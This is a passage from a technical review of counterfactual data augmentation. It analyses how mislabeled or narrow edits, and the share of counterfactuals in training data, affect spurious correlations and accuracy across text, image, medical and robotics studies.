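If the error rates are roughly right, the errors did the classifier little harm. Nearly a quarter of the word-list edits and a third of the meaning-graph edits failed to flip the target sentiment, yet accuracy fell by less than half a point. Antonym swaps did far more harm in the beer reviews that Plyler and colleagues edited, but the settings differ in several ways, including that a filter in the aspect study had already removed more than half of the word-list edits before training.

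Even the poor word-list edits improved accuracy on counterfactual test pairs, from 62.8% after training on originals alone to 64.1%. Bad edits can therefore help on one test while hurting slightly on another. The validated edits raised accuracy to 74.6%, but they may have had an advantage because Rafiuddin and colleagues also used their own system to make counterfactual test pairs.

### When removing the errors made little difference

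The clearest evidence that errors can be harmless comes from images. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (Le, Lal and Howard, 2023) used a language model to replace one noun in each photo caption, for example changing "remote" to "toy" in a caption about a child holding a remote. An image generator then drew pictures for the original and edited captions, keeping the rest of the scene as similar as possible. The resulting dataset has 34,820 captioned images.

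Professional annotators saw each image with both captions and chose the one that fitted better. They picked the intended caption for 73% of the images and the other one for 13%. For the rest, they said both captions fitted or neither did. They picked the intended caption for 79% of images drawn from original captions and 67% of those drawn from edited ones. When three annotators labelled the same image, they mostly agreed, with a kappa of 0.74.

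Le and colleagues used these images to train CLIP, a pretrained model that matches pictures with text, and tested it on photographs from another collection, Flickr30k. The score is the percentage of searches in which the right match was among the first one, five or ten results, averaged over these three cutoffs and over both directions of search (picture to text and text to picture).

| Training data | Image–caption pairs | Score |
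|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 13,928 | 89.06 |
| Half real, half counterfactual | 13,928 | 89.05 |
| Real plus unchecked counterfactual data | 34,820 | 89.53 |
| Real plus approved counterfactual data | 34,313 | 89.36 |

*Averages over 25 runs.*

The score was 0.17 points lower after training on approved pairs alone, when it should have been higher if the wrong pairs had been doing harm. The two training sets were almost the same size and came from the same generator, so this comparison isolates the effect of human approval better than the comparisons between different editors do.

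There are still reasons to doubt that the result applies to text classifiers. When Le and colleagues examined 100 of the supposed errors, 15 were mistakes by the annotators. In another 15, both captions were true because one noun included the other, as with "kids" and "girls". In half of the sample, the picture lacked an object or detail from the caption, often one unrelated to the changed noun. For example, a cat in a kitchen and a cat in a field still make a useful pair if both pictures lack the tray that the captions mention.

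These errors are therefore milder than failed flips. A picture that lacks a tray is a slightly worse example of its caption, but training on it doesn't teach CLIP that kitchens and fields are the same. The closest equivalent to a failed flip is the 13% of images for which people preferred the wrong caption. CLIP had also learned from many other pictures before this training and already scored 84.13 without it. The counterfactual pairs added only about half a point to what it gained from real photographs, so errors could not have removed much benefit.

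When the changed noun referred to people, as in "woman" to "girl", about 45% of the pairs failed the human check, compared with 27% overall. These errors might have done more harm on a test set where such distinctions mattered more.

### When variety is the limit

Correct labels don't make counterfactuals as useful as new examples. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) compared the two in a medical setting where they could vary the number of labels. They used a collection of about 187,000 chest X-rays to train a classifier to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs.

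To create a spurious correlation, the researchers chose training scans so that most men were healthy and most women had the condition. A generative model then produced one artificial scan for each real one, with the proportions reversed. In one version it altered real scans to make counterfactuals, and in the other it generated scans from scratch. The researchers also varied the share of labels they kept, from 1% to 100%.

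| Labels available | No added scans | With counterfactuals | With new artificial scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.2 | 87.1 | 86.4 |
| 20% | 81.7 | 85.0 | 85.6 |
| 10% | 80.4 | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| 5% | 78.0 | 80.4 | 82.4 |
| 1% | 75.4 | 79.1 | 81.0 |

*Chance in percent that the classifier ranks a scan with the condition above one without it. Averages over four strengths of correlation, for the version of the generator that models cause and effect.*

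Both kinds of artificial scan, counterfactuals and new scans, helped on average whatever share of the labels was used. With all the labels, the counterfactuals did slightly better, perhaps because they looked more realistic. With 5% or 1% of the labels, the new scans did about 2 points better.

Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the counterfactuals lacked variety. A counterfactual is always a version of a scan already in the training set, so a few labelled patients can yield only a few kinds of image. Measurements of the images' spread showed that the new scans were more varied than the counterfactuals, especially when labels were scarce. The minimal edits of SNLI pairs also lacked variety.

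The researchers didn't vary the two causes separately, so wrong labels could still have contributed. According to a trained predictor, 6% to 7% of the edits meant to add or remove fluid failed to do so. Unintended changes to other features were much more common. When the same version of the generator was used to change only lung size, the diagnosis also changed in about 31% of cases, although it should have stayed the same under the causal model.

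The results also depended on the test data. On a second collection of X-rays, classifiers trained with 10% of the labels scored 89.7% with added counterfactuals, 89.2% with new artificial scans, and 87.3% without any added scans.

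## What happens as the counterfactual share grows

Most of the experiments on faulty edits added counterfactuals in one fixed proportion, but the same edits can help in one proportion and hurt in another. Equal numbers of originals and counterfactuals cancel a spurious correlation between a feature and one of two labels, while a larger share of counterfactuals reverses it. Wrong labels also weaken the causal feature more as the share grows.

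### A model with two labels

Plyler and Chi analysed errors in a training set that is half originals and half counterfactuals. The model below extends their calculation to any share of counterfactuals. This extension is illustrative and has not been published.

Suppose two labels are equally common, and a causal feature and a spurious feature each point to one of them. A feature's association with the label is again measured by how far its match rate exceeds 50%. Let *p* be the counterfactual share. Among the counterfactuals, let *e* be the rate of failed flips, *w* the rate of wrong-span edits and *v* the rate of side edits. The remaining counterfactuals are correct.

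Correct edits and side edits change the causal feature along with the label, so its association stays the same. Failed flips and wrong-span edits change only the label, which reverses the association. In the whole training set, the causal feature's association is therefore multiplied by

(1 − *p*) + *p*[1 − 2(*e* + *w*)] = 1 − 2*p*(*e* + *w*).

Only wrong-span edits and side edits change the spurious feature. Its association is multiplied by

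(1 − *p*) + *p*[(*w* + *v*) − (1 − *w* − *v*)] = 1 − 2*p*(1 − *w* − *v*).

Suppose the causal feature matches the label in 90% of the original examples and the spurious feature matches it in 80%. Suppose also that one flip in five fails and the editors make no other mistakes, so *e* = 0.2 and *w* = *v* = 0.

| Counterfactual share | Causal feature matches the label | Spurious feature matches the label |
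|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 80% |
| 25% | 86% | 65% |
| 50% | 82% | 50% |
| 75% | 78% | 35% |
| 100% | 74% | 20% |

Raising the counterfactual share from zero to 50% removes the spurious correlation and weakens the causal feature by 8 points. Raising it further weakens the causal feature at the same rate, while the spurious correlation grows again in the opposite direction. At 75%, the spurious feature is as informative as it was at 25%, but the causal feature is weaker.

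When counterfactuals make up more than about 92% of the training data, the reversed spurious feature predicts the label better than the causal feature does. With no originals, a classifier that always chose the opposite of the label the spurious feature indicates would be right on 80% of the training labels, compared with 74% for one that followed the causal feature. If every flip succeeded, the causal feature would stay at 90%, and the reversed spurious feature could not overtake it.

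Wrong-span edits and side edits delay the balance, because they leave some of the spurious correlation in the counterfactuals. It then disappears at

*p* = 1 / [2(1 − *w* − *v*)].

With 10% failed flips, 10% wrong-span edits and 20% side edits, counterfactuals must make up 71% of the training data to remove the spurious correlation. At that share, the causal feature has lost 29% of its association with the label. If more than half of the edits change the spurious feature, no counterfactual share removes the correlation.

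### What a classifier does with both features

The match rates describe each feature separately, but a classifier can combine them. Suppose that in the example's original texts, whether one feature matches the label is independent of whether the other does. At a counterfactual share of 50%, the spurious feature alone does not predict the label. But among texts whose causal feature indicates "positive", the label is positive 79% of the time if the spurious feature agrees and 85% if it disagrees.

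The failed flips cause this difference. Each one puts a wrong label on an unchanged text. The two features agree in most unchanged texts, so agreement becomes a weak sign of a wrong label. A classifier that uses both features would therefore still rely slightly on the spurious one, but in reverse. In this example, that reliance disappears at a share of about 41%.

The linear model of Joshi and He can show how the share affects accuracy. Take the earlier example, with one causal and one spurious feature of equal strength, and edits that move the causal feature all the way to the opposite class unless the flip fails. With unlimited data, the regression weights are proportional to

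causal: 2(1 − 2*pe*) − (1 − 2*p*)(1 − 2*p* + 2*pe*),

spurious: 2(1 − 2*p*) − (1 − 2*pe*)(1 − 2*p* + 2*pe*).

The table gives the resulting accuracy on correctly labelled originals. Out of domain, the spurious feature has a mean of 0 and no relation to the label.

| Counterfactual share | In-domain, no errors | Out-of-domain, no errors | In-domain, 20% failed flips | Out-of-domain, 20% failed flips |
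|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.1 | 76.0 | 92.1 | 76.0 |
| 25% | 89.2 | 83.2 | 89.4 | 83.0 |
| 50% | 84.1 | 84.1 | 81.5 | 84.0 |
| 75% | 75.4 | 83.2 | 61.1 | 79.8 |
| 100% | 50.0 | 76.0 | 27.6 | 63.4 |

*Accuracy in percent, calculated from the formulas.*

Even when the edits are perfect, out-of-domain accuracy rises and then falls as the counterfactual share grows. The curve is symmetrical around an equal mix of original and counterfactual examples, because a classifier that relies on the spurious feature in reverse does as badly on new sources as one that relies on it in the original direction. In-domain accuracy falls throughout, since the spurious feature is useful there.

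Failed flips reduce out-of-domain performance by only 0.1 points when half the data is counterfactual, but by 3.4 points when the share is 75% and 12.6 points when it is 100%. They weaken the causal feature, which does little harm when no other feature predicts the label but more when the reversed spurious correlation is strong.

These figures leave out several things that matter in practice. They assume unlimited data, so replacing varied originals with repetitive edits does no harm. The model also assumes that errors are spread evenly over all texts and that editors change every causal feature, so it does not cover incomplete edits.

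### More than two labels

With more labels, a training set can hold a larger share of counterfactuals before a correlation reverses. Suppose there are *K* labels and the editor is equally likely to choose any of the *K* − 1 new ones. A spurious feature points to one label, matches the original label at a rate *a*, and stays the same in the edit. It matches the new label only if it didn't match the old one and the editor happened to choose the label it points to. Its match rate in the whole training set is

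(1 − *p*)*a* + *p*(1 − *a*)/(*K* − 1).

This equals 1/*K*, the rate expected by chance, when *p* = (*K* − 1)/*K*. That means a counterfactual share of 50% for two labels, 67% for three and 90% for ten. Reaching this share takes one counterfactual of each original text for each of the other labels, so that every text appears once under every label.

The combined NLI set of Kaushik and colleagues has three labels, and 80% of its examples are counterfactual. That is more than the share that would balance the labels for a feature that survives in all five versions of a pair, as the topic of the photo often does. One version has the original label and each of the other two labels appears on two versions, so the topic becomes evidence against the original label.

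The original and its two premise edits share a hypothesis, so any clue in that hypothesis is exactly balanced across the labels. The two hypothesis edits then add whatever clues the editors wrote. A dataset can therefore be past the point of balance for some features but not for others, and its overall share of counterfactuals doesn't show which.

### Telling the causes apart

Accuracy can fall at high shares for several reasons, which would show up differently in experiments:

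- Wrong labels do more harm as the number of bad edits grows, and better edits should remove the problem.
- Reversal happens past the balance even with perfect edits, but only if the edits change the label.
- Narrow edits, which keep changing the same few features, can do more harm as the dataset grows, even if the share stays the same.
- The loss of ordinary examples matters when counterfactuals replace originals instead of joining them.

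### Equal parts in sentiment, sexism and hate speech

Sen and colleagues report the most direct test in the appendix to their 2021 study. They kept the training set the same size, replaced increasing proportions of the original examples with human-written counterfactuals, and trained logistic regressions five times in each setting.

As the counterfactual share grew, in-domain scores fell steadily for sentiment, sexism and hate speech. Out-of-domain scores rose at first and then fell, and the share at which they began to fall differed by task. Sen and colleagues conclude that equal proportions work best. They suspect the later decline comes from cues specific to the edited texts, such as words that editors often use.

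For sentiment and hate speech, where editors changed labels in both directions, reversal alone could produce both the steady in-domain decline and a peak when the counterfactual share is near one half. The turning points could differ because the rates of misplaced edits differ, and such edits move the balance point above one half.

Sen and colleagues describe the in-domain decline as proportional to the counterfactual share. For sentiment, the score fell from 0.86 with no counterfactuals to 0.81 with half, so a proportional decline would bring it to 0.76 with only counterfactuals. But the SVM that Kaushik and colleagues trained only on the revised reviews scored 58.3% on the same test reviews. The two linear classifiers aren't identical, but the gap suggests that the decline gets steeper past one half, as predicted in the calculated table.

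Sexism is different because every edit turned a sexist post into a non-sexist one. In the earlier example, 8% of sexist posts and 2% of ordinary non-sexist ones mention football. If half of the training posts remain sexist, the rate among the non-sexist posts becomes

(1 − 2*p*) × 2% + 2*p* × 8%.

This reaches 8% only at *p* = 50%, when edited posts have replaced every ordinary non-sexist one. The correlation can disappear but cannot reverse. If the researchers kept the two labels equally common, something else must have caused the decline for sexism, such as the editors' own cues or the loss of ordinary non-sexist posts.

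Replacing original texts with counterfactuals made the training sets less varied. A logistic regression on single words has about one weight per distinct word in its training set. The sentiment classifier had 18,478 weights when none of its training texts were counterfactual and 16,282 when half were, a drop of 12%. For hate speech, the drop was 7%. These drops are modest, but a counterfactual share above half would leave even fewer independent texts.

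The kind of edit mattered as well as the share. When Sen and colleagues varied the proportions of different kinds of edit, edits to gendered words worked particularly well for detecting sexism, while the results for hate speech detection were more mixed. It is therefore unlikely that one share is best for all kinds of edit.

It's also unclear whether the turning point applies to pretrained models, since the published curve is only for logistic regression. When Kaushik and colleagues trained models on revised reviews alone, BERT scored 80.4% on original reviews, 22 points more than the SVM. A model that depends less on genre should lose less accuracy when the genre correlation reverses.

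### More edits at a similar share

Joshi and He varied the amount of counterfactual data, not its share. Their counterfactual sets contain originals as well as edits, so a larger set doesn't necessarily have a higher share of edits. They compared each set with an ordinary dataset of the same size.

On NLI, counterfactuals lost their advantage at about 2,000 examples because the scores of models trained with them levelled off, while those of models trained on ordinary pairs kept improving. The narrow range of edits is a more likely explanation than wrong labels, since the 2019 researchers had checked the labels.

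The results for BoolQ's yes-or-no questions were worse. Joshi and He tested RoBERTa on questions from MultiRC and measured F1 because one answer was more common than the other. With about 1,000 training examples, counterfactual and ordinary data gave similar scores. As the counterfactual set grew, the out-of-domain score of the model trained on it fell.

A lack of new information can explain why the score levels off, but not why it falls. For the score to fall, the additional data must have taught RoBERTa something that didn't apply to MultiRC, or made it forget something that did. Joshi and He suspect that it overfitted to a few types of edit. They didn't test this by adding the same number of more varied edits, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

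In initial tests, they also found that RoBERTa did no better than guessing when trained only on counterfactual data for BoolQ, so they kept most of the ordinary questions in their experiments on types of edit.

A small experiment with numerical data also found diminishing returns. *Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals* (2025) trained XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, on synthetic data with zero, one or four counterfactuals added per training example (shares of 0%, 50% and 80%). With few training examples, counterfactuals improved the classifier, but the benefit shrank as their number increased. The researchers suggest this happened because the counterfactuals for each example were too similar to one another.

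Counterfactuals helped less with 500 training examples, when the classifier already performed nearly as well as one trained on 18,000. How much a given share helps therefore depends on how much the classifier can still learn from ordinary data. With two labels, reversal could also occur at a share of 80%, and this experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of a lack of variety.

In image-caption training, adding counterfactuals kept helping up to a one-to-one ratio with the original pairs. *CF-VLM* (2025) fine-tuned a CLIP-type model on captioned images and on edited versions of both the images and the captions. Without counterfactuals, the model's accuracy on ConMe, a test with replaced objects, attributes and relations, was 54.43%. The gains began to slow when there were 60% to 80% as many counterfactuals as original pairs, and accuracy reached 59.13% when there were equal numbers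 of each.

This range covers counterfactual shares from zero to one half of the whole training set, so it doesn't show what happens when counterfactuals outnumber the originals. The two-label model also doesn't apply directly, because each edited picture has its own correct caption instead of one of two fixed labels. The test resembles the training edits, which favours the counterfactuals.

*CF-VLM* provides evidence that the range of edits matters. Leaving out edits to attributes lowered accuracy on attribute questions by 2.2 points. The drop was 2.9 points on object questions without object edits, and 3.3 points on relation questions without relation edits. More edits may help only while they still cover what the test requires.

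### Good and bad edits in growing amounts

If wrong labels cause the harm, better edits should change whether performance rises or falls as the counterfactual share grows. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked at this in image classification in *LeapFactual*. In that field, programs usually create counterfactuals by searching for a small change to an image that alters a classifier's prediction.

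Such a search often stops just past the classifier's learned boundary, which may not be the true boundary between the classes. For example, a program might alter a handwritten 8 until the classifier labels it a 6, although the image still lacks important features of a 6. If someone adds this image to the training set as a "6", it is a failed flip, because its label comes from the classifier's mistake.

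Cao and colleagues developed a method that moves images further, so that they also cross the true boundary. On galaxy images, standard counterfactuals did more harm as their share of the training data grew, while the more reliable ones from this method did more good. This is the clearest support for the noise explanation, because whether a larger share helped or hurt depended on the quality of the edits. Reversal alone would not explain this difference, since it affects correct edits too.

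The share model predicts the same contrast for the causal feature. If *e* is 0.4, the feature keeps 80% of its association at a counterfactual share of 25%, and 60% at a share of 50%. If *e* is 0.05, it keeps 97.5% and 95% at those shares.

Wang and colleagues also compared better and worse edits in their MACRO experiment, but they added at most one counterfactual per original and did not vary the amount, so their results don't show how the effect changes as the counterfactual share grows.

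*CREST* did vary the amount, but its results are harder to interpret. The researchers trained a small rationale model on 22,500 IMDb reviews plus machine-written counterfactuals, whose number ranged from 1% to 100% of the number of reviews. In all but the largest set, they included only counterfactuals that a classifier judged to have the target sentiment. They tested the model on Amazon and Yelp reviews and on two sets of short texts about films, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2.

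| Counterfactuals added, relative to originals | Share of the training set | Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 76.5 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 88.5 |
| 1% | 1% | 77.2 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 88.8 |
| 2% | 2% | 76.2 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 89.6 |
| 4% | 4% | 77.7 | 80.8 | 87.0 | 89.8 |
| 8% | 7% | 76.6 | 80.2 | 86.1 | 88.2 |
| 85% | 46% | 76.8 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 88.0 |
| 100%, unfiltered | 50% | 76.7 | 80.6 | 86.4 | 89.1 |

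*Accuracy in percent, averaged over five random seeds.*

Accuracy was highest when the researchers added 4% counterfactuals. At 85%, it was below the baseline on three of the four test sets, but at 100% it was above the baseline on all four. Most of these differences are within the variation between seeds. On Rotten Tomatoes, for instance, the standard deviation without counterfactuals was 1.6 points, more than the gain at 4%. The gains on Amazon and Yelp were larger relative to the variation, but they are the best results from the six amounts tested.

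Cancelling spurious correlations can't explain the gain at 4%, because a feature that matched the label 80% of the time would still match it about 78% of the time. Reversing them can't explain the dip at 85% either, because the counterfactual share stays below one half.

Wrong labels don't explain the dip well. If edits that failed to flip the label had caused it, putting the rejected edits back should have made it worse, but the unfiltered set did better than the filtered one on three test sets and almost as well on the fourth. In a separate check on the 2019 reviews, a RoBERTa classifier agreed with the target label for 75.8% of unfiltered counterfactuals and 86.4% of filtered ones.

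How *CREST* weights its training examples may matter more than the number of counterfactuals. It multiplies the loss on each counterfactual by a factor *α*, which the researchers set to 0.01 because that gave good in-domain accuracy. They take the good result at 100% as a sign that they chose *α* well.

If this factor applied to every row, each counterfactual had only a hundredth of the weight of an original. Adding as many counterfactuals as originals would then give them about 1% of the total weight, and adding 4% as many would give them about 0.04%. The experiment would provide almost no evidence about high shares, and many of the differences between rows would probably be due to chance.

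### Training with no originals

One robot control experiment raised the counterfactual share to 100%. In *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024) used their method, CAIAC, to train a simulated robot arm from recorded demonstrations in a kitchen.

The recordings contained a spurious correlation. There were about 50 demonstrations of opening a microwave, always with a nearby cabinet open, and about 50 of moving a kettle, always with the cabinet closed. In the test, the cabinet was closed for both tasks, so only the kettle task matched the training data.

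CAIAC estimates which objects the robot's actions affect at each moment. It then replaces the states of the other objects with states from other recordings and keeps the robot's action the same. For example, it can put a closed cabinet into a recording of the robot opening the microwave. These counterfactuals change a spurious feature and keep the action, which serves as the label, so they resemble gender swaps more than label flips.

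Armengol Urpí and colleagues varied the proportion of counterfactuals in each training batch from 0 to 1. Success on the kettle task hardly changed. On the microwave task, success rose with the proportion of counterfactuals up to 0.9, but when the batches contained only counterfactuals, it fell and varied widely between training runs. The results are averages over ten runs with ten attempts per task.

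Reversal can't explain this drop. If the replacement states come equally from both sets of recordings, the cabinet is closed in a fraction *p*/2 of the microwave examples, which is 45% at a share of 90% and 50% at 100%. The correlation keeps weakening as the share grows and disappears only at 100%, so going from 90% to 100% should have helped slightly.

The researchers attribute the drop to selection bias and conclude that training needs some real data. Their method swaps only objects it classifies as unaffected by the robot, so the generated examples may represent some situations too often and others too rarely. Real recordings can compensate for this. The method also doesn't check every new combination, because the check would be unreliable, so a small fraction of the examples are physically impossible.

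This is the best evidence that removing all the real data can do harm, but it doesn't explain why the kettle task was unaffected. If training without it damaged the robot's general skill, performance on that task should have dropped too. The harm may be limited to situations that appear only in the generated data, where no correct recordings offset errors in the swaps.

Results from another method fit this idea. That method often misjudged which objects the robot was affecting and created many impossible examples. With equal parts real and counterfactual data, the robot could still move the kettle, and Armengol Urpí and colleagues suggest that the real recordings were enough for that task. But the robot did badly on the microwave task, for which the original data had no example with the cabinet closed.

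## Ways to use imperfect counterfactuals

Errors in counterfactuals do more damage as their share of the training set grows, so the usual first step is to remove bad counterfactuals before training.

### Filtering out wrong labels

A filter keeps an edited text only if a classifier, or a language model acting as a judge, predicts the target label for it. In *CREST*, a classifier picks out the words that matter most to its own prediction, a language model replaces them to fit the opposite label, and the same classifier checks the result. Filtering raised the percentage of edited SNLI pairs that a separate RoBERTa model labelled as intended from 75.5% to 96.4%.

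That figure measures how often two classifiers trained on SNLI agree, not how often the labels are correct. On film reviews, RoBERTa assigned the target label to 93.2% of the edits from one version of *CREST* and to 93.4% of human edits. But in a small study of 50 reviews, people rated the human edits as more valid.

A filter can also remove too little. Paranjape and colleagues trained six question-answering models on the same data with different random seeds, and kept a generated question only if at least five of them gave the intended answer. This discarded about 5% of the questions. In hand-checked samples of 100, 30% were faulty before filtering and 25% after. Even if every discarded question was faulty, filtering could only lower the rate to about 26%, so most of the faulty questions got through. Because the six models learned from the same examples, they probably made many of the same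 mistakes.

The more serious problem is that a judge trained on the original data may rely on the same spurious feature that the counterfactuals are meant to correct for. This can happen because the original data alone don't distinguish that feature from a causal one, as Joshi and He show with a linear model.

In the beer reviews, the label describes the smell, and praise for the taste is the spurious feature. Suppose 60 of 100 edits are correct, 10 are failed flips, 10 are wrong-span edits and 20 are side edits. A filter whose judge relies only on taste rejects all 60 correct edits, because they don't change what the review says about taste, and accepts the wrong-span and side edits, because they do.

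| Filter | Edits kept | Wrong labels among them | Smell's association kept | Taste's association kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| Judge relies on smell | 80 | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Judge relies on taste | 30 | 33% | 85% | 100% |

*Calculated for 100 originals plus the edits that pass, using the share model from the previous section.*

Augmentation removes most of the taste shortcut when the edits are unfiltered, but none of it when the taste judge filters them, and a third of the edits that remain after filtering have the wrong label. A real judge would use both features, so the effect would be weaker, but the judge would still reject good edits most often where the spurious feature is strongest.

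A judge that was not trained on the biased dataset is less likely to rely on its shortcuts. In *Truth or Twist?*, classifiers trained on the news dataset missed most of the topic changes that people saw, while general language models missed fewer. Someone checking a filter should also read a sample of the rejected edits, because the accepted ones don't show how many good edits the filter threw away. Repeated rounds of augmentation help only if the first model is already mostly right.

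Feder and colleagues suggest a way to check counterfactuals without judging their labels. They test statistically whether rewritten clinical notes differ from real notes by the same caregiver about similar patients. A similar test of label-flipping edits could reveal stock phrases or garbled text, but it could miss a fluent review with the wrong label.

### Making broader edits

Filtering does not help when correct edits keep changing the same few words. A generator can produce more varied edits if it is allowed to change more of the text.

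Howard and colleagues first extract the words that name a review's subject, such as "movie" and "plot devices". They then generate text with a language model fine-tuned only on text of the opposite sentiment, using a search procedure that penalises outputs that lack these words but does not restrict the other words.

One of their examples is a positive review by someone who had to rent a Dreamcast console to play a game and can't wait to buy it for another console. Wang and Culotta's automatic method changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", which left the review positive. The looser method produced "Unfortunately it's not nearly as good as the dreamcast ps2 version."

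RoBERTa classifiers trained with these looser edits beat those trained with two kinds of automatic minimal edit on every test set except the original IMDb reviews, where they matched the best. They also beat classifiers trained with human edits in most out-of-domain tests, but did worse than them on test reviews that people had edited.

Looser edits lose some of the control that makes cancellation work. They keep the subject words, so a word like "horror" should still cancel, but other features may change with the label. In one example, the generator turned a complaint about a film of *Wuthering Heights* into praise that mentions Jean Renoir, a director the original doesn't mention. If the generator often adds famous directors to positive reviews, their names become a new shortcut. Howard and colleagues found that the edits still need to resemble the originals fairly closely to be useful.

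*CREST* shows that a program's edits may miss the target label more often when they change less of the text. The researchers measured the edit distance between each review and its counterfactual, scaled by length. For human edits to film reviews, it was 0.14. With 30% of the words masked, *CREST*'s edits had a distance of 0.33, and RoBERTa gave the target label to 75.8% of them. With half the words masked, the distance was 0.66, and RoBERTa gave the target label to 93.2%.

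Paranjape and colleagues use retrieved passages to vary their edits. For a question about the captain of Richmond Football Club, their system might retrieve a passage about the women's team and ask who captained that team. About half of the resulting edits changed the person or thing the question was about, 30% changed what the question asked about it, and only 1% were negations. The system therefore largely avoids the frequent negation that created a shortcut in the NLI edits.

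Retrieval seems to matter. When the researchers generated extra questions from the original questions' passages, a model trained with them answered 30.6% of biomedical questions correctly, fewer than with questions generated from retrieved passages or with no generated questions. But a retrieved passage differs from the original in topic, length and vocabulary as well as in the answer, so the pair no longer isolates the difference that matters.

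### Training on the difference within a pair

Ordinary augmentation shuffles originals and counterfactuals together and ignores which counterfactual was made from which original. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020) argue in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* that this pairing is the most useful information in the data.

Their method works on the numerical features that a pretrained network computes for each input. Let *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ be the features of an original and its counterfactual, and let *g*ᵢ be the gradient of the classifier's output at *x*ᵢ, which is the direction in which a small change to the input alters the output most. *Gradient supervision* adds this term to the usual loss:

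1 − *g*ᵢ·(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) / (‖*g*ᵢ‖ ‖*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ‖).

The term is 0 if the gradient points from the original to the counterfactual, and 1 if it is perpendicular to that direction. Minimizing the term therefore trains the classifier to respond to whatever the editor changed. Each training step needs two extra backward passes through the network.

Teney and colleagues tested this on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. They made counterfactuals by masking the relevant parts of the picture. In the test data, the first words of a question predicted different answers than in training. Compared with using the counterfactuals as ordinary examples, gradient supervision raised test accuracy from 46.0% to 46.8% but lowered validation accuracy from 63.3% to 62.4%. With a weaker model trained on one type of question, it slightly lowered test accuracy, from 45.0% to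 44.7%. They also report out-of-domain gains on sentiment analysis and natural language inference.

The method treats every difference within a pair as causal, so it is vulnerable to misplaced edits. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, so the extra term pulls the weights towards the average direction of the edits. If 80% of edits change only the causal feature and 20% change only the spurious one, the term pulls the causal and spurious weights towards a ratio of 4 to 1. The formula divides each edit by its length, so a failed flip that swaps "great" for "lovely" counts as much as a complete change of verdict. Incomplete edits are also a problem, because the average direction is zero for any causal feature that editors leave alone.

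*CREST* uses the pairing in a different way. Let *z* mark the words that its rationale model selects in the original and *z̃* those it selects in the counterfactual. The training loss is

*L*(original) + *α* *L*(counterfactual) + *λ*(‖*z* − *z*\*‖² + ‖*z̃* − *z̃*\*‖²),

where *z*\* marks the words that the generator chose to replace and *z̃*\* marks the words it put in. The last part, the *agreement term*, penalises the classifier for selecting words away from the edit.

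The agreement term raised accuracy on the four out-of-domain sentiment tests by 0.2 to 0.6 points over plain augmentation with the same edits, which is within the variation between runs. On the human-edited SNLI pairs, however, accuracy was 67.0% with the term, 71.6% with plain augmentation and 71.1% with no counterfactuals. This may be because the term makes the new classifier rely on the kinds of word the generator replaced, while human editors often changed something else. If the generator replaced spurious words, the term would also teach the new classifier to rely on them.

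### Pairs that should get the same prediction

The method in *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025), first circulated as Noisy Counterfactual Matching, has a stronger guarantee but needs a different kind of pair. The two inputs differ only in something irrelevant, such as whether the same bird appears against land or water, so the correct label is the same for both, as with a gender swap.

The method works on fixed features from a pretrained network and has three steps:

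1. For each of *k* pairs, subtract one member's features from the other's to get a difference *δ*ⱼ.
2. Compute the matrix (1/*k*) Σⱼ *δ*ⱼ*δ*ⱼᵀ, which records how much the pairs differ in each direction, and find the *r* directions with the most variation.
3. Remove those directions from all the training data and fit a classifier to what remains.

For a linear classifier with weights *w*, the last step is the same as requiring *Pw* = 0, where *P* projects onto the removed directions, so changing the background along those directions cannot change the prediction.

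A few hundred imperfect pairs can be enough because the method uses all the pairs together to estimate only a few directions. Suppose the difference within each pair is a true change of background plus random noise of variance *σ*² in every direction. On average, the noise adds *σ*² to the variance in every direction, so the background directions still vary the most. Chance can tilt the estimated directions, but less so as the number of pairs grows.

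Bai and colleagues prove an upper bound on the classifier's loss in a new setting. It assumes that some set of directions predicts the label in the same way everywhere, and that *r* is large enough to cover all the unstable ones. The bound is the sum of four parts:

- the loss of the best classifier that uses only the stable directions;
- the effect of changes in how common different stable features are;
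- the cost of removing any stable directions by mistake;
- a constant times (√*ρ* + *ρ*)√(*h*/*k*) + *ρh*/*k*.

In the last part, *ρ* is *σ*² divided by the strength of the weakest background signal in the pairs. The bound holds with probability 1 − *η*, and *h* is the number of features plus log(1/*η*). With 512 features, *η* = 0.05 and *ρ* = 0.01, the expression is about 0.18 for 256 pairs and about 0.04 for 4,096 pairs. If *ρ* is 1, it is about 4.8 for 256 pairs. A small set is therefore enough only if the noise is weak compared with every change the classifier should ignore.

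Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random noise. Suppose every pair changes the background by one unit, and a fraction *q* of the pairs also changes the causal feature by two units, in directions unrelated to the background change. The mean squared change is then 1 along the background direction and 4*q* along the causal one. If *q* is more than a quarter, removing the single direction that varies most removes the causal feature instead of the background.

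The main experiments used 256 pairs of images showing the same handwritten digit in two colours and 240 pairs showing the same bird against two backgrounds. The researchers compared their method with one that penalises a model for making different predictions for the two images in a pair. This penalty discourages the model from responding to any difference between the images, including noise.

| Training method | Digits | Birds, worst group |
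|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.0 | 52.7 |
| With the penalty | 57.2 | 66.8 |
| With directions removed | 67.9 | 70.1 |

*Accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs. The worst group is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy.*

The gain is much smaller for a training method that already uses group labels. GroupDRO, which focuses training on the worst-performing group, scored 79.8% on birds without removing the directions and 81.9% with them removed.

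Bai and colleagues also deliberately varied the noise, which few studies of imperfect counterfactuals do. They used digits with two coloured cues that each matched the label 95% of the time in training but pointed to the wrong label in the test. More noise made the estimated directions less accurate and lowered test accuracy, while more pairs improved both. With 4,096 pairs, their method scored 80.0% and the penalty 71.4%. The penalty, which is simpler, was competitive when there were few pairs, so it may do as well when good pairs are scarce.

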